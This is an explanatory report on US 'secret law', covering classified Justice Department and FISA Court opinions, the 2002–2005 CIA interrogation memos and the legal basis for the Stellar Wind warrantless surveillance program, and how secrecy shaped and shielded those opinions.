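# Secret law and the classified legal opinions behind US intelligence programs

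## What secret law is and who makes it

Secret law consists of legal authorities and interpretations that a government treats as binding but withholds from the public. In the United States, it mostly concerns national security. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, found that it underlies surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), terrorist watch lists and targeted killings, and called it an entrenched feature of national security governance. Much of it consists of secret opinions interpreting public statutes, written by lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) or by judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court.

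The federal torture statute, for example, defines torture as an act intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering. In a secret 2002 memo, OLC lawyers concluded that physical pain was severe enough only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They also concluded that the laws against torture did not bind a president acting as commander in chief. *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein 2016) recounts that the public learned of this from *The Washington Post* in June 2004. Anyone who read the statute in the intervening two years would have misunderstood what American interrogators could do. Starting in 2006, the FISA Court also secretly interpreted Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision on business records, to allow the collection of nearly all Americans' phone records.

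### What counts as law, and as secret

*Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (Rudesill 2015) examined all three branches of the federal government and concluded that the charge of secret law was well founded in each. The article defines secret law, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), as "legal authorities that require compliance" but that the government classifies or otherwise keeps from the public. Applying this definition requires a test for whether a document is law and another for whether it is secret, since officials issue many documents that are neither law nor especially secret.

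To decide whether a pronouncement is law, Goitein, who wrote for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, asks whether it binds the officials it addresses and sets a standard for future conduct. The idea of binding effect comes from cases under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies make rules. In those cases, courts treat a document as law if it looks binding on its face or if the agency applies it as though it were binding. Goitein concedes that this is somewhat circular, but the test is still usable because it directs attention to what officials do with a document rather than to its title. The Attorney General's Guidelines for FBI investigations sound like advice, but they meet the test because an agent needs approval from the FBI's director or another senior official to depart from them.

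A law differs from a single command because it sets a standard for the future. In May 2013 President Obama issued classified guidance on when the government could capture or kill terrorism suspects overseas. That guidance was law in Goitein's sense, but a decision to strike one man under it was not. An interpretation also counts as law if OLC or a court decides what a word in a statute means and agencies act on that meaning. The interpretation then has the force of the statute for as long as it stands.

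Secrecy comes in degrees. Four administration lawyers worked out the legal case for the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and they could not consult even the Attorney General. Other opinions circulate among several agencies and reach committees of Congress. Goitein counts all of these as secret law if the public cannot see them, partly because legislators have little incentive to press hard on rules their voters cannot see. This definition is easy to apply, but it treats an opinion known to four people the same as one known to four hundred, even though the number of readers greatly affects whether anyone catches a mistake. Some people would define secret law more narrowly and object only when a government hides a law from those who must obey it, which would allow rules for officials to be kept from the public. Goitein answers that a rule about surveillance also determines how much privacy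 everyone else has.

### Secret facts and secret rules

Intelligence agencies need to keep certain facts secret, such as whom they are watching, which company is helping them, and what a new technique can do. A secret rule instead settles what a statute permits the government to do, in the current case and every later one. Rudesill distinguishes the two as "secret fact" and "secret law".

The government can publish the rules for surveillance and still keep individual operations secret, as it does with criminal wiretaps. Congress published the wiretap rules in 1968, and anyone can look up what investigators must show a judge before they listen in, but the investigators do not announce whose phone they are tapping. Goitein points out that nobody in the intelligence agencies has argued that Congress should have kept those rules secret, even though they might in theory tip off some targets. Rules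 also tend to last longer than operations. An operation may be over in days, but officials can keep using the legal interpretation behind it to authorize new ones until somebody withdraws it.

In an actual opinion, legal rules are harder to separate from facts about how a program works. One of the court orders released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022) concerned a surveillance technique that is still classified. The FISA Court wanted to know which part of the statutory definition of "electronic surveillance" the technique fell under. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the difficulty was deciding whether the technique picked up wire or radio communications, because the statute defines "wire communication" but not "radio communication." In March 2010 the court ordered the government to supply legal briefs and a detailed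 technical description, because it wanted the technical facts in order to settle the legal question.

The usual remedy is to publish the opinion and black out the facts. The government did so again with ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023), redacting the decisions to protect sources and methods. Outside readers have to trust that the redactions serve that purpose, because they can't tell whether a black bar covers a target's name or a paragraph of legal argument.

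### The institutions

Most of this law is secret because it is classified. An executive order allows officials to classify information if they could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and the order makes no exception for law. The classification system began with the military, and President Truman extended it to almost every federal agency in 1951. The most sensitive material is kept in "compartments". Even an official with a high clearance cannot see a compartmented program, or the legal opinion behind it, until they have been "read in", or formally granted access to that program.

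Before the Cold War, the United States had little law that it hid on purpose. One exception was a set of three statutes about disputed territory in Florida, which Congress passed around the time of the War of 1812 and kept from the public until 1818. Over the next century and more, when people had trouble reading the law, the cause was usually bad printing and poor distribution. The phrase "secret law" dates from the congressional hearings on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 statute under which anyone may request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them.

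OLC advises the president and the agencies on what the law allows. Congress gave that job to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the office by regulation. OLC may give its advice in a formal signed opinion, a letter, an email or a phone call, and the executive branch treats all of it as binding. In 2015 the head of the office described formal opinions as "a very small piece" of what it does, so a count of them would miss most of its work.

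The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the main statute on intelligence surveillance inside the United States, created the FISA Court. The Chief Justice picks the court's judges from among federal trial judges. They sit in closed session and usually hear only from the government. The government can appeal a denial to a three-judge panel, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which also operates in secret. A company that receives a surveillance order may contest it, but Goitein found only one known challenge before 2013.

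Supporters of the 1978 act compared the court's work to that of a magistrate who signs search warrants, a job that produces very little law. The comparison held for a long time. Judge James Robertson, who served on the court from 2002 to 2005, could recall no written opinions apart from a published case of 2002. But from 2004 the administration of President George W. Bush began asking the court to approve whole surveillance programs, which required it to decide what the statute allowed. The court had published three surveillance decisions by 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about its rulings.

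FISA leaves much surveillance abroad to Executive Order 12333, a public order that President Reagan issued in 1981. The order lets agencies target Americans overseas only if the Attorney General determines that they are agents of a foreign power. But OLC lawyers had concluded in a classified opinion that "An executive order cannot limit a President." On their view, a president who departs from a published order has simply modified or waived it, and does not have to notify the public. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse persuaded the administration to declassify that passage and quoted it on the Senate floor in December 2007. The published text of Executive Order 12333 therefore describes the actual rules only while the president chooses to follow it, and outsiders cannot find out how often presidents have departed from it.

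The House and Senate intelligence committees do most of the oversight in Congress. Congress set them up after a special Senate investigation, the Church Committee, exposed widespread abuses by the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. They do most of their work in private. From 2011 to 2014, the Senate committee held 165 closed hearings and 15 open ones. Since 2004, the Attorney General has had to give the intelligence and judiciary committees copies of FISA Court opinions that contain significant interpretations of FISA.

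Congress and the president also make secret law directly. Rudesill found 124 provisions in 68 statutes passed since 1977 that purported to give legal force to classified annexes, the secret documents that accompany intelligence and defense bills. Presidents issue national security directives, which bind agencies as executive orders do. Of the 41 that Goitein could identify from President Obama, 9 were made public when issued.

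### How much of it there is

Nobody outside the government can count secret law accurately, and people inside may not be able to either. OLC keeps a "classified daybook" of its classified opinions, but it omits the compartmented ones. Only someone with access to every compartment could read a complete list of those, and Goitein thinks few people besides the president would have that access. OLC therefore has no internal reason to compile one.

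Through FOIA requests, Goitein obtained partial and heavily redacted lists. The most useful was a chart of classified legal advice from 2002 to 2009, on subjects that included detention, interrogation, intelligence activities and the law of armed conflict. Of its 93 entries, 11 were drafts or informal outlines and 82 were final opinions, memoranda and letters. OLC had left only eight of those 82 legible. Goitein took the other 74 to be documents that remained entirely classified, and "at least 74" became the best-known figure in the debate.

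Goitein also tried to estimate what share of OLC opinions were classified. The chart, the daybook and the other lists together showed at least 135 classified opinions between 1998 and 2013, compared with 529 unclassified ones, so about one in five was classified. Some documents may appear on more than one list, and OLC could not tell Goitein how many. The figure of 135 assumes as much overlap as possible. With no overlap, the total would be 162 and the share closer to a quarter.

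Both OLC numbers are minimums. The chart covers one family of subjects, the lists may not include every compartmented program, and advice given over the phone may have left no document to list. Goitein acknowledges that some of the 74 documents may only have applied an existing standard to a new situation, in which case there are fewer distinct secret rules than documents. The figures are from 2016, and some of those documents may have become public since.

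For the FISA Court, Goitein relied on an estimate that the Justice Department volunteered. Between 25 and 30 significant opinions and orders from mid-2003 to mid-2013 were still classified in 2016, while at most 19 from the same decade were public. "Significant" meant that the Attorney General had reported them to Congress as containing an important interpretation of the law. The estimate excluded rulings that the department did not regard as significant, so it too was a minimum.

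A later count was higher than that estimate. After EFF sued under FOIA for the court's significant rulings, the government searched its files from 2003 to 2015. It identified 79 rulings and released 73 of them in 2017 and 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A judge let it withhold the other six. The 2016 figures imply only 44 to 49 rulings, for a period about two years shorter. Either the department's estimate was too low or the two counts treated orders differently.

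The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2022* (2021) directed the Director of National Intelligence to review the court's older decisions for release. On August 12, 2022, the director's office (ODNI) published redacted versions of the last seven rulings since 2003 that the Justice Department had labeled significant. They were the six from the lawsuit and a seventh that ODNI had held back through an administrative error. ODNI explained that two of the seven contained no significant interpretation of their own because the court had set out its reasoning in an opinion released in 2018.

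By the government's count, no significant FISA Court rulings from 2003 to 2015 remained wholly secret. EFF disputes that the disclosure was complete. The government released the seven documents with heavy redactions, and its search did not cover rulings the court made between 1978 and 2003.

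## How a classified Justice Department opinion binds agencies and protects officials

OLC's opinions on CIA interrogation are unusually well documented because the Justice Department eventually released the memos, along with an ethics investigation of the lawyers who wrote them. The Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009) follows the first opinions almost day by day, but it has gaps because most of the lead author's emails no longer existed and most of the White House and CIA lawyers involved would not talk to the investigators. OLC also wrote classified opinions on warrantless surveillance after 2001 and on the 2025 strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs.

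### From request to signature

In the spring of 2002 the CIA had custody of Abu Zubaydah, whom it described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members. The agency wanted to interrogate him harshly, but its lawyers worried that interrogators could face charges under the torture statute. John Bellinger, the legal adviser to the National Security Council, later told the Office of Professional Responsibility that the CIA wanted the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute. Bellinger arranged a meeting with John Yoo, a deputy at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

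The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) describes how it normally handles requests in an internal memo, *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010). An agency should ask a concrete question about something it plans to do and send its own legal analysis. OLC may then seek the views of other agencies that have expertise or a stake in the answer, but it will not show them the request unless the requesting agency agrees. An agency that expects another department to object therefore has some power to keep that department out of the review, even when the request is not classified.

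In 2002, only a few officials were allowed to know about the opinion on interrogation. Yoo recalled Bellinger saying that the State Department should not know, although the torture statute implements a treaty. Attorney General John Ashcroft restricted access within the Justice Department to six officials, including himself. The research and early drafting went to a junior lawyer who had recently joined OLC and had some time available.

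The lawyers first showed a draft to people outside OLC in July. Michael Chertoff, the head of the department's Criminal Division, flatly refused to promise anyone immunity in advance. An FBI representative said the bureau would not take part in such interrogations, whether or not they were legal, or in any further discussion of them. The bureau's withdrawal left the discussions without a critic that had long experience of questioning suspects.

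On July 15, Yoo told the junior lawyer that the memo would not address possible defenses to a torture charge or the president's powers as commander in chief. The next day they met White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales, and afterwards they began writing sections on both. Patrick Philbin, another OLC deputy, urged Yoo to remove the sections and recalled him replying, "They want it in there." Yoo said that he, Philbin and Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, had felt that something was missing. The Office of Professional Responsibility thought it likely that somebody at the White House meeting had asked for the additions, perhaps because Chertoff had refused the CIA. No document proves this, but it fits the dates better than Yoo's account does.

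Philbin was the "second deputy" on the memo. OLC has a second deputy review each opinion before the head of the office signs it, and in a secret matter this may be the only review by someone who did not write the draft. Philbin still had doubts on the night of August 1, but he told Bybee that he could sign because the passages Philbin disliked were not needed to find the CIA's techniques lawful. The White House wanted the work finished by the end of that day, and Bybee signed after 10 p.m.

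Bybee signed two memos. The first, addressed to Gonzales, dealt with the torture statute in general. It had no classification marking, but officials kept it from the public. The second, a classified memo to the CIA's acting general counsel, John Rizzo, approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding. The Office of Legal Counsel (2002) stated in this second memo that its advice was based on facts the CIA had supplied.

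Hardly anyone could question those facts. Two years later Daniel Levin, who was then running OLC, asked how the CIA kept prisoners awake for days and was surprised to learn that nobody at OLC had asked before. The CIA typically shackled them standing up, naked except for a diaper, with their hands chained to the ceiling.

### The statute and the memo's reading of it

The torture statute requires the pain or suffering to be "severe" and "specifically intended", but it does not define "severe". In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), the memo to Gonzales, the lawyers first consulted dictionaries, which suggested pain that is hard to endure. They then searched federal law for "severe pain" and found it in statutes on health benefits. Under those statutes, a patient has a medical emergency if the symptoms, which may include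 severe pain, would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious harm without prompt treatment. The lawyers derived the memo's organ-failure standard from this definition.

The inference is backwards because the health statutes treat severe pain as a possible sign of a dangerous condition, which does not mean that only dangerous conditions cause it. A broken finger can hurt terribly without threatening any organ. Before the signing, Philbin had objected that no identifiable level of pain comes before organ failure, and that the standard therefore gave interrogators no usable guidance. The ethics investigators first argued that lawyers had no authority to compare unrelated statutes. They dropped that argument after Yoo and Bybee showed that courts do so, and settled on the narrower criticism that the health statutes had nothing in common with the torture statute and did not define severe pain.

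The lawyers also read "specifically intended" narrowly. Causing severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective", and knowing that it would result was not enough, though they warned that a jury would probably infer intent from such knowledge. Levin told the Office of Professional Responsibility that this reasoning would excuse someone who hit a prisoner with a hammer to make him talk, and called it "just ridiculous". Chertoff had told Yoo that the analysis might be right "in law school" but that he would not want to defend a case on it before a jury.

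Another claim was that the statute could not constrain a president at war. OLC lawyers who later reviewed the same argument in a military memo wrote that it failed to give proper weight to Congress's powers over the subject. Yoo answered "Sure" when the ethics investigators asked him whether a president could legally order the extermination of a village of civilians.

The investigators concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duties. Margolis (2010), an associate deputy attorney general, overruled both findings in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, but he called the lawyers' memo flawed in its treatment of severe pain, presidential power, self-defense and an Israeli court decision. He considered the sections on intent and several other points debatable,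 but said they leaned toward a narrow reading of the statute "at every turn".

Outside lawyers noticed these problems within weeks of the memo's leak in 2004. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it "embarrassingly weak", and more than 100 lawyers, academics and retired judges asked for an investigation. The scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended it as a dispassionate legal analysis that properly left morality and policy aside. Goitein argues that legal interpretations get worse when outside experts cannot comment on them, and this memo is a good example. But secrecy was not the only cause. Jack Goldsmith, who later led OLC, blamed the memo's poor quality on fear after the September 11 attacks, White House pressure and Yoo's unusually expansive view of presidential power.

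### Why agencies follow an opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) calls the advice it gives on the Attorney General's behalf "controlling" in its 2010 rules. Before OLC will advise an agency whose head the president cannot freely dismiss, the agency must agree in writing to follow the answer. Courts do not have to accept OLC's opinions, but OLC acknowledges that many of the questions it answers will probably never reach a court, in which case its advice may be final. At the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Secret Law and the Threat to Democratic and Accountable Government* (2008), Senator Russ Feingold quoted Goldsmith's description of OLC's precedents as "law for the executive branch".

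OLC opinions bind military lawyers even when they disagree, as a dispute over interrogation showed in 2003. After the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, objected to harsh interrogations at Guantanamo Bay, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the techniques and set up a working group to study the issue. The Pentagon's general counsel asked OLC to advise the group. *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States* (Yoo, 2003), issued on March 14, repeated almost all of the August 2002 memo. It added that ordinary criminal laws, such as those against assault and maiming, did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of enemy combatants.

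Yoo had instructions to keep the August memo's existence from the working group, so its members did not know that OLC had already committed itself to this reasoning for the CIA. They did see the reasoning, and several of them attacked it. Major General Thomas Romig, the Army's top uniformed lawyer, wrote that techniques under consideration might violate domestic and international law. Yoo told the Office of Professional Responsibility that he generally answered such critics by saying they were raising policy points, not legal ones. He also signed his memo for the group without Philbin's agreement. In April the group issued a report that adopted much of Yoo's analysis but left out the comparison with organ failure. OLC's view overrode the critics' objections, and they could not appeal to anyone outside the government while the memo was secret.

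Officials then classified the memo. J. William Leonard, who had run the office that oversees classification, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "absolutely nothing" in it deserved to be classified. He said it had reportedly been classified partly to keep it from the military services' lawyers.

Agencies can also disagree with OLC about what it has told them. The CIA had approval to use the ten techniques on Abu Zubaydah, but it relied on the same memo for later prisoners without asking again. It also relied on a 2003 list of legal "bullet points" that its general counsel said OLC had helped prepare. The vice president and the Attorney General were shown a slide based on the list that July. In June 2004, Goldsmith informed the CIA that the bullet points had never been an OLC opinion, which anyone could have checked if OLC's opinions had been published.

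### Leak, withdrawal and renewal

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion normally stays in force until the office withdraws it or the president overrides it. The office gives its past opinions great weight and is reluctant to depart from them. Before a secret opinion is reconsidered, someone with access to it must also think it is worth reopening.

Goldsmith withdrew the military memo about nine months after Yoo signed it. The August 2002 memo contained essentially the same analysis, but it stayed in effect until the June 2004 leak. The White House then asked Goldsmith to reaffirm it. He concluded he could not, told Ashcroft so on June 15 and submitted his resignation the next day. He recalled "enormous consternation" among officials who thought the whole interrogation program was in jeopardy.

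The classified memo approving the techniques remained in effect. On August 6, Levin, Goldsmith's successor, approved waterboarding for another prisoner in a letter that called the question "close and difficult".

Levin wrote the public replacement very differently from the original, consulting nearly all the lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Criminal Division, the Solicitor General, the CIA, and the State and Defense Departments. OLC's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), which appeared on December 30, rejected the organ-failure standard and accepted that severe physical suffering could amount to torture even without severe pain. It also dropped the discussion of presidential power as unnecessary. But in a footnote, Levin wrote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions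 would change. A careful reader could infer that other opinions remained in force but could not tell what they allowed.

On May 10, 2005, Levin's successor, Steven Bradbury, signed two secret memos. One, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2005), treated the public December opinion as controlling and still approved thirteen techniques, including waterboarding. Bradbury reasoned that each application of water would last no more than forty seconds, so the distress would be too brief to count as severe physical suffering. The other memo approved combining the techniques. A third, dated May 30, found that they did not violate the treaty's separate ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, a conclusion Levin had thought "very, very hard" to reach.

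Bradbury circulated his drafts much more widely within the government than Yoo had. Philbin could not accept the memo on combined techniques, and Deputy Attorney General James Comey asked for changes to it that Bradbury did not make. The approvals went ahead despite these objections. Meanwhile, the opinion available to the public seemed to have tightened the law.

Six days after the first two memos, Bradbury issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005), which he told the ethics investigators was partly a response to "the shortcomings of the past". In its 2010 revision, the office adopted a presumption that it should publish significant opinions promptly, and told its lawyers to avoid abstract questions and deal fairly with arguments on all sides. The August 2002 memo had done neither. But the presumption does not hold if an opinion contains classified information,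 and the agency that classified the information decides whether to release it. The CIA therefore had a large say in whether outsiders could ever check the legal work in the memos written for it.

In January 2009 President Obama ended the opinions' force with an executive order that barred officials from relying on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between September 11, 2001 and January 20, 2009. In April OLC withdrew the classified August 2002 memo and the three memos of May 2005. In June Barron, its acting head, withdrew an opinion on CIA techniques that Bradbury had signed in July 2007 (*Withdrawal of Office of Legal Counsel Opinion*, 2009).

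### How reliance protects officials

A withdrawn opinion can still protect the people who acted on it. Goldsmith, in a passage that the Office of Professional Responsibility quotes, described OLC's power to interpret criminal law as the power to give officials "what is effectively an advance pardon". A prosecutor would have to charge someone for conduct that the prosecutor's own department had approved. The prosecutor would also have difficulty proving intent, since a defendant who honestly believed that no prohibited harm would follow may not have had the intent the statute requires.

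The CIA got much of this protection even though Chertoff had turned down its request. In July 2002, Yoo wrote to Rizzo that interrogators could show good faith by consulting experts and reading the professional literature on a technique's effects. The CIA then sent OLC a psychological assessment of Abu Zubaydah and reports on American troops who had undergone similar techniques in training. OLC cited this research in its classified August memo as evidence that the interrogators lacked the intent to torture. The trainees were a poor comparison because they knew they were in a course that would soon end and rarely faced the waterboard more than once, whereas CIA interrogators used it on Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times.

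Congress wrote a related defense into the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which also banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. The defense applies to US personnel who are prosecuted or sued over the interrogation of foreigners suspected of terrorism. The government must have authorized the practice and determined that it was lawful at the time. The defendant must also not have known that it was unlawful, and "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor in that test, but a court could still reject the defense if the conduct was plainly criminal. In 2006 Congress extended the defense to war-crimes prosecutions over conduct going back to September 11, 2001.

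In practice, prosecutors decided the matter before any court could. When the Obama administration released the classified memos in April 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the department would not prosecute people who had acted in good faith and within OLC's advice. The department's ethics office recommended reexamining some detainee abuse cases that the department had declined to prosecute, and that August Holder asked a prosecutor, John Durham, to examine whether interrogators had gone beyond the advice. Durham opened full investigations into two deaths in custody, and the department closed both in 2012 without charges.

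The case for this protection is that an interrogator has no practical way to second-guess the Justice Department. An official who honestly describes an act to the government's own lawyers and is told it is legal has done what a careful official should do. If a later administration could prosecute that person, officials would have reason to refuse lawful but risky work, or to stop asking for legal advice. Courts accept a version of this principle for ordinary citizens. In 1959 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they had a right to refuse.

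Officials' claim that they relied on legal advice is weaker if their agency helped shape the advice or did not follow it. The CIA's inspector general reviewed interrogation tapes and found that interrogators had poured large volumes of water continuously over Abu Zubaydah's mouth and nose, while the classified memo described small amounts on a damp cloth. A CIA lawyer watched the same tapes and concluded that the interrogators had complied. The Justice Department's inspector general found signs that harsh techniques may have started before OLC approved any of them. While the advice was secret, outsiders could not judge whether officials had followed it. When the department released the ethics report, the ACLU called on it, in *Justice Department Report Reveals New Details About Development And Justification Of Torture*, to expand the criminal investigation.

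The lawyers who wrote the opinions also escaped discipline. Margolis accepted that Yoo and Bybee had shown poor judgment, but he did not think they had broken a clear professional rule, and he called the question of Yoo's intent "close". He counted in Yoo's favor that Yoo had had very few people to consult. He also gave weight to the memos' limited audience in deciding that their errors had not harmed the client. The secrecy that kept critics from seeing the opinions thus helped excuse the lawyers who wrote them. Margolis declined to refer either man to the bar. By then Bybee had been a federal appeals judge for almost seven years.

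## The secret legal basis for warrantless surveillance, 2001–2007

John Yoo also wrote the first legal opinions for a secret surveillance program, and the White House let even fewer lawyers work on them than on the interrogation memos. On October 4, 2001, President Bush signed a classified order that let the NSA collect communications inside the United States without going to court. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, collected the content of international phone calls and emails, as well as phone and email metadata, the records that show who contacted whom and when. Bush renewed the order, usually every 30 to 45 days, until early 2007.

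Congress appeared to have ruled out warrantless surveillance. FISA generally requires the government to get an order from the FISA Court before it wiretaps anyone inside the country for intelligence purposes. Federal law makes FISA and the criminal wiretap statute the "exclusive means" for such surveillance, and FISA forbids officials to conduct it "except as authorized by statute".

Most of what the public knows about how lawyers got around these provisions comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008. The inspectors general of five agencies published a short version, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) gives the fullest account of the lawyers' work, but it remained classified for almost six years. The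 government released a redacted text after *The New York Times* sued under FOIA, according to PBS's *U.S. releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report* (2015), and a fuller one in September 2015. Yoo and Attorney General John Ashcroft would not talk to the investigators, who never established how Yoo got the job.

### Yoo's argument

The program started before anyone had written a legal opinion on it. David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, drafted the order after meetings with Michael Hayden, the NSA's director. Ashcroft approved its "form and legality" on the day he first heard of the program. Daniel Levin, then an adviser to Ashcroft, recalled Ashcroft saying that someone had pushed the order in front of him and told him to sign. Yoo had already written two memos about a hypothetical surveillance program, but his first opinion on the actual program is dated November 2, four weeks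 after it began.

In that opinion, Yoo conceded that FISA "purports to be the exclusive statutory means" for this kind of surveillance. But he argued that a president has inherent power as commander in chief to order warrantless searches that protect national security, so a statute removing that power would be unconstitutional. Courts try to avoid reading a statute in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts unless Congress has clearly demanded that reading, and Yoo asserted that Congress had not done so in FISA. He therefore read FISA as only a "safe harbor", a procedure the president could use but did not have to.

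Yoo also argued that the program did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. He compared intercepting international calls to searching travelers at the border. He said the amendment was aimed mainly at abuses by law enforcement and did not restrict surveillance in direct support of military operations. He thought the program was reasonable even if the amendment did apply. The Supreme Court had allowed drug tests and sobriety checkpoints without warrants where the government's need outweighed the intrusion on privacy, and Yoo argued that no need was greater than the nation's security.

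The weakest step in Yoo's argument is the claim that Congress had not spoken clearly. FISA lets the president conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, so it is hard to conclude that Congress never meant to regulate wartime surveillance. Yoo did not mention that provision. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Any lawyer writing on this question would expect to address Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case, in which he wrote that a president who defies the will of Congress acts with power "at its lowest ebb".

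Yoo made the same claim about FISA in another classified memo in February 2002. Steven Bradbury, then head of OLC, disowned it in January 2009 as "not supported by convincing reasoning".

### Who could read the opinions

Bush personally decided which officials got access to the program, apart from those operating it. Until Yoo left in May 2003, only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI had access: Ashcroft, Yoo and James Baker, who ran the office that submitted applications to the FISA Court. Yoo worked alone on Stellar Wind, and warned in the memo that the document had not gone through "the usual editing and review process". Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, did not know the program existed and learned of Yoo's role from the press. Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access, but neither ever got it.

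Baker learned of the program more or less by accident. An FBI colleague told him that "there is something spooky going on", and he then noticed strange, unattributed language in a surveillance application. The FBI would not explain it. Levin pressed the White House to give Baker access to the program. The White House agreed to tell the FISA Court's presiding judge only after Baker later refused to handle an application that contained information from the program. The court's other judges did not know.

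The NSA's lawyers could not read the opinion that supposedly made their agency's work legal. A few weeks after the program began, the general counsel, Robert Deitz, asked Addington for a copy. Addington refused but read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure phone line. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002, according to *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel. When he asked for the opinions in late 2003 for an audit, Addington angrily refused. Jack Goldsmith, who had just taken over OLC, found this "shocking" and thought the NSA might have caught Yoo's mistakes early.

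Deitz nevertheless told Hayden that the program was lawful. Another senior NSA lawyer said he had felt no need to see the memos because his main concern was whether "Justice was comfortable with it". Ashcroft's signature reassured Hayden, but Ashcroft's only legal adviser on the program was Yoo. Several offices therefore seemed to have approved the program, but their approval all depended on Yoo's unreviewed work. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said it was also important for the private companies that cooperated to know the Attorney General had approved the program.

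The renewals had similar problems. Each one came with an assessment of the terrorist threat, which OLC used to judge whether the program was still reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The CIA wrote these assessments until a new counterterrorism center took over in May 2003. The Offices of Inspectors General found that the analysts who wrote the early assessments did not know their purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, that recommended continuing the surveillance. If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, CIA lawyers asked for more threat information or a rewrite. Officials came to call the later assessments "scary memos". The threat from al-Qaeda was real, but this process was unlikely to produce a recommendation to stop the surveillance.

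### The review and the hospital visit

Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in May 2003. A former telecommunications lawyer, he visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the program worked. He found that Yoo had ignored the 15-day provision and misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. Philbin decided he had to "build from the ground up". Goldsmith joined him in November, after Philbin persuaded Addington that a new opinion would lack credibility unless the head of OLC signed it. Goldsmith thought 99 out of 100 lawyers in Philbin's position would have relied on the existing memos.

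In December and January, the two men told Ashcroft to keep approving the program while they worked, because they thought Yoo's reasoning was flawed but had not concluded that the program was illegal. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, later explained that OLC looks for the "best view of the law" when the government proposes to do something. Because Stellar Wind was already running, they asked only whether reasonable arguments could support it. The White House had started the program before getting a legal opinion, which in effect made it easier to justify.

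On March 5, 2004, Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith and Philbin concluded that the opinions did not, because Yoo had never accurately described some of the collection. The declassified report blacks out the main activity in dispute, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it was the bulk collection of internet metadata. The order was due to expire on March 11. Ashcroft had gone into hospital on March 4 with severe pancreatitis, and Comey was exercising his powers. At a White House meeting on March 9, Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives, but Comey still refused to approve the disputed activity.

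The next evening Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to the hospital. Gonzales brought the renewal order for Ashcroft to sign. Comey heard they were coming and got there first, along with Goldsmith and Philbin. Ashcroft had undergone surgery the day before and was on morphine. In Comey's account, he lifted his head from the pillow, set out his objections to the program and said that his view did not matter, "because I'm not the Attorney General". He pointed to Comey. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, arrived minutes later. He recorded that Ashcroft had also complained that the White House's secrecy rules kept him from getting the advice he needed.

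Gonzales did not recall Ashcroft agreeing with Comey during the visit, and he said he would not have sought a signature from a man unfit to give one. But Philbin's account and notes Goldsmith made at the time support Comey's account.

Bush renewed the program the following morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the Attorney General's. No law required the Attorney General to sign. The new order stated that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced FISA, and that Ashcroft had already approved the activities now in dispute. Ashcroft later called the statement about his approval "inappropriate" and wrote that he had misunderstood what he was approving. The White House removed that statement from later orders. Hayden agreed to continue the program without the Justice Department, partly because the NSA's own lawyers told him it was legal.

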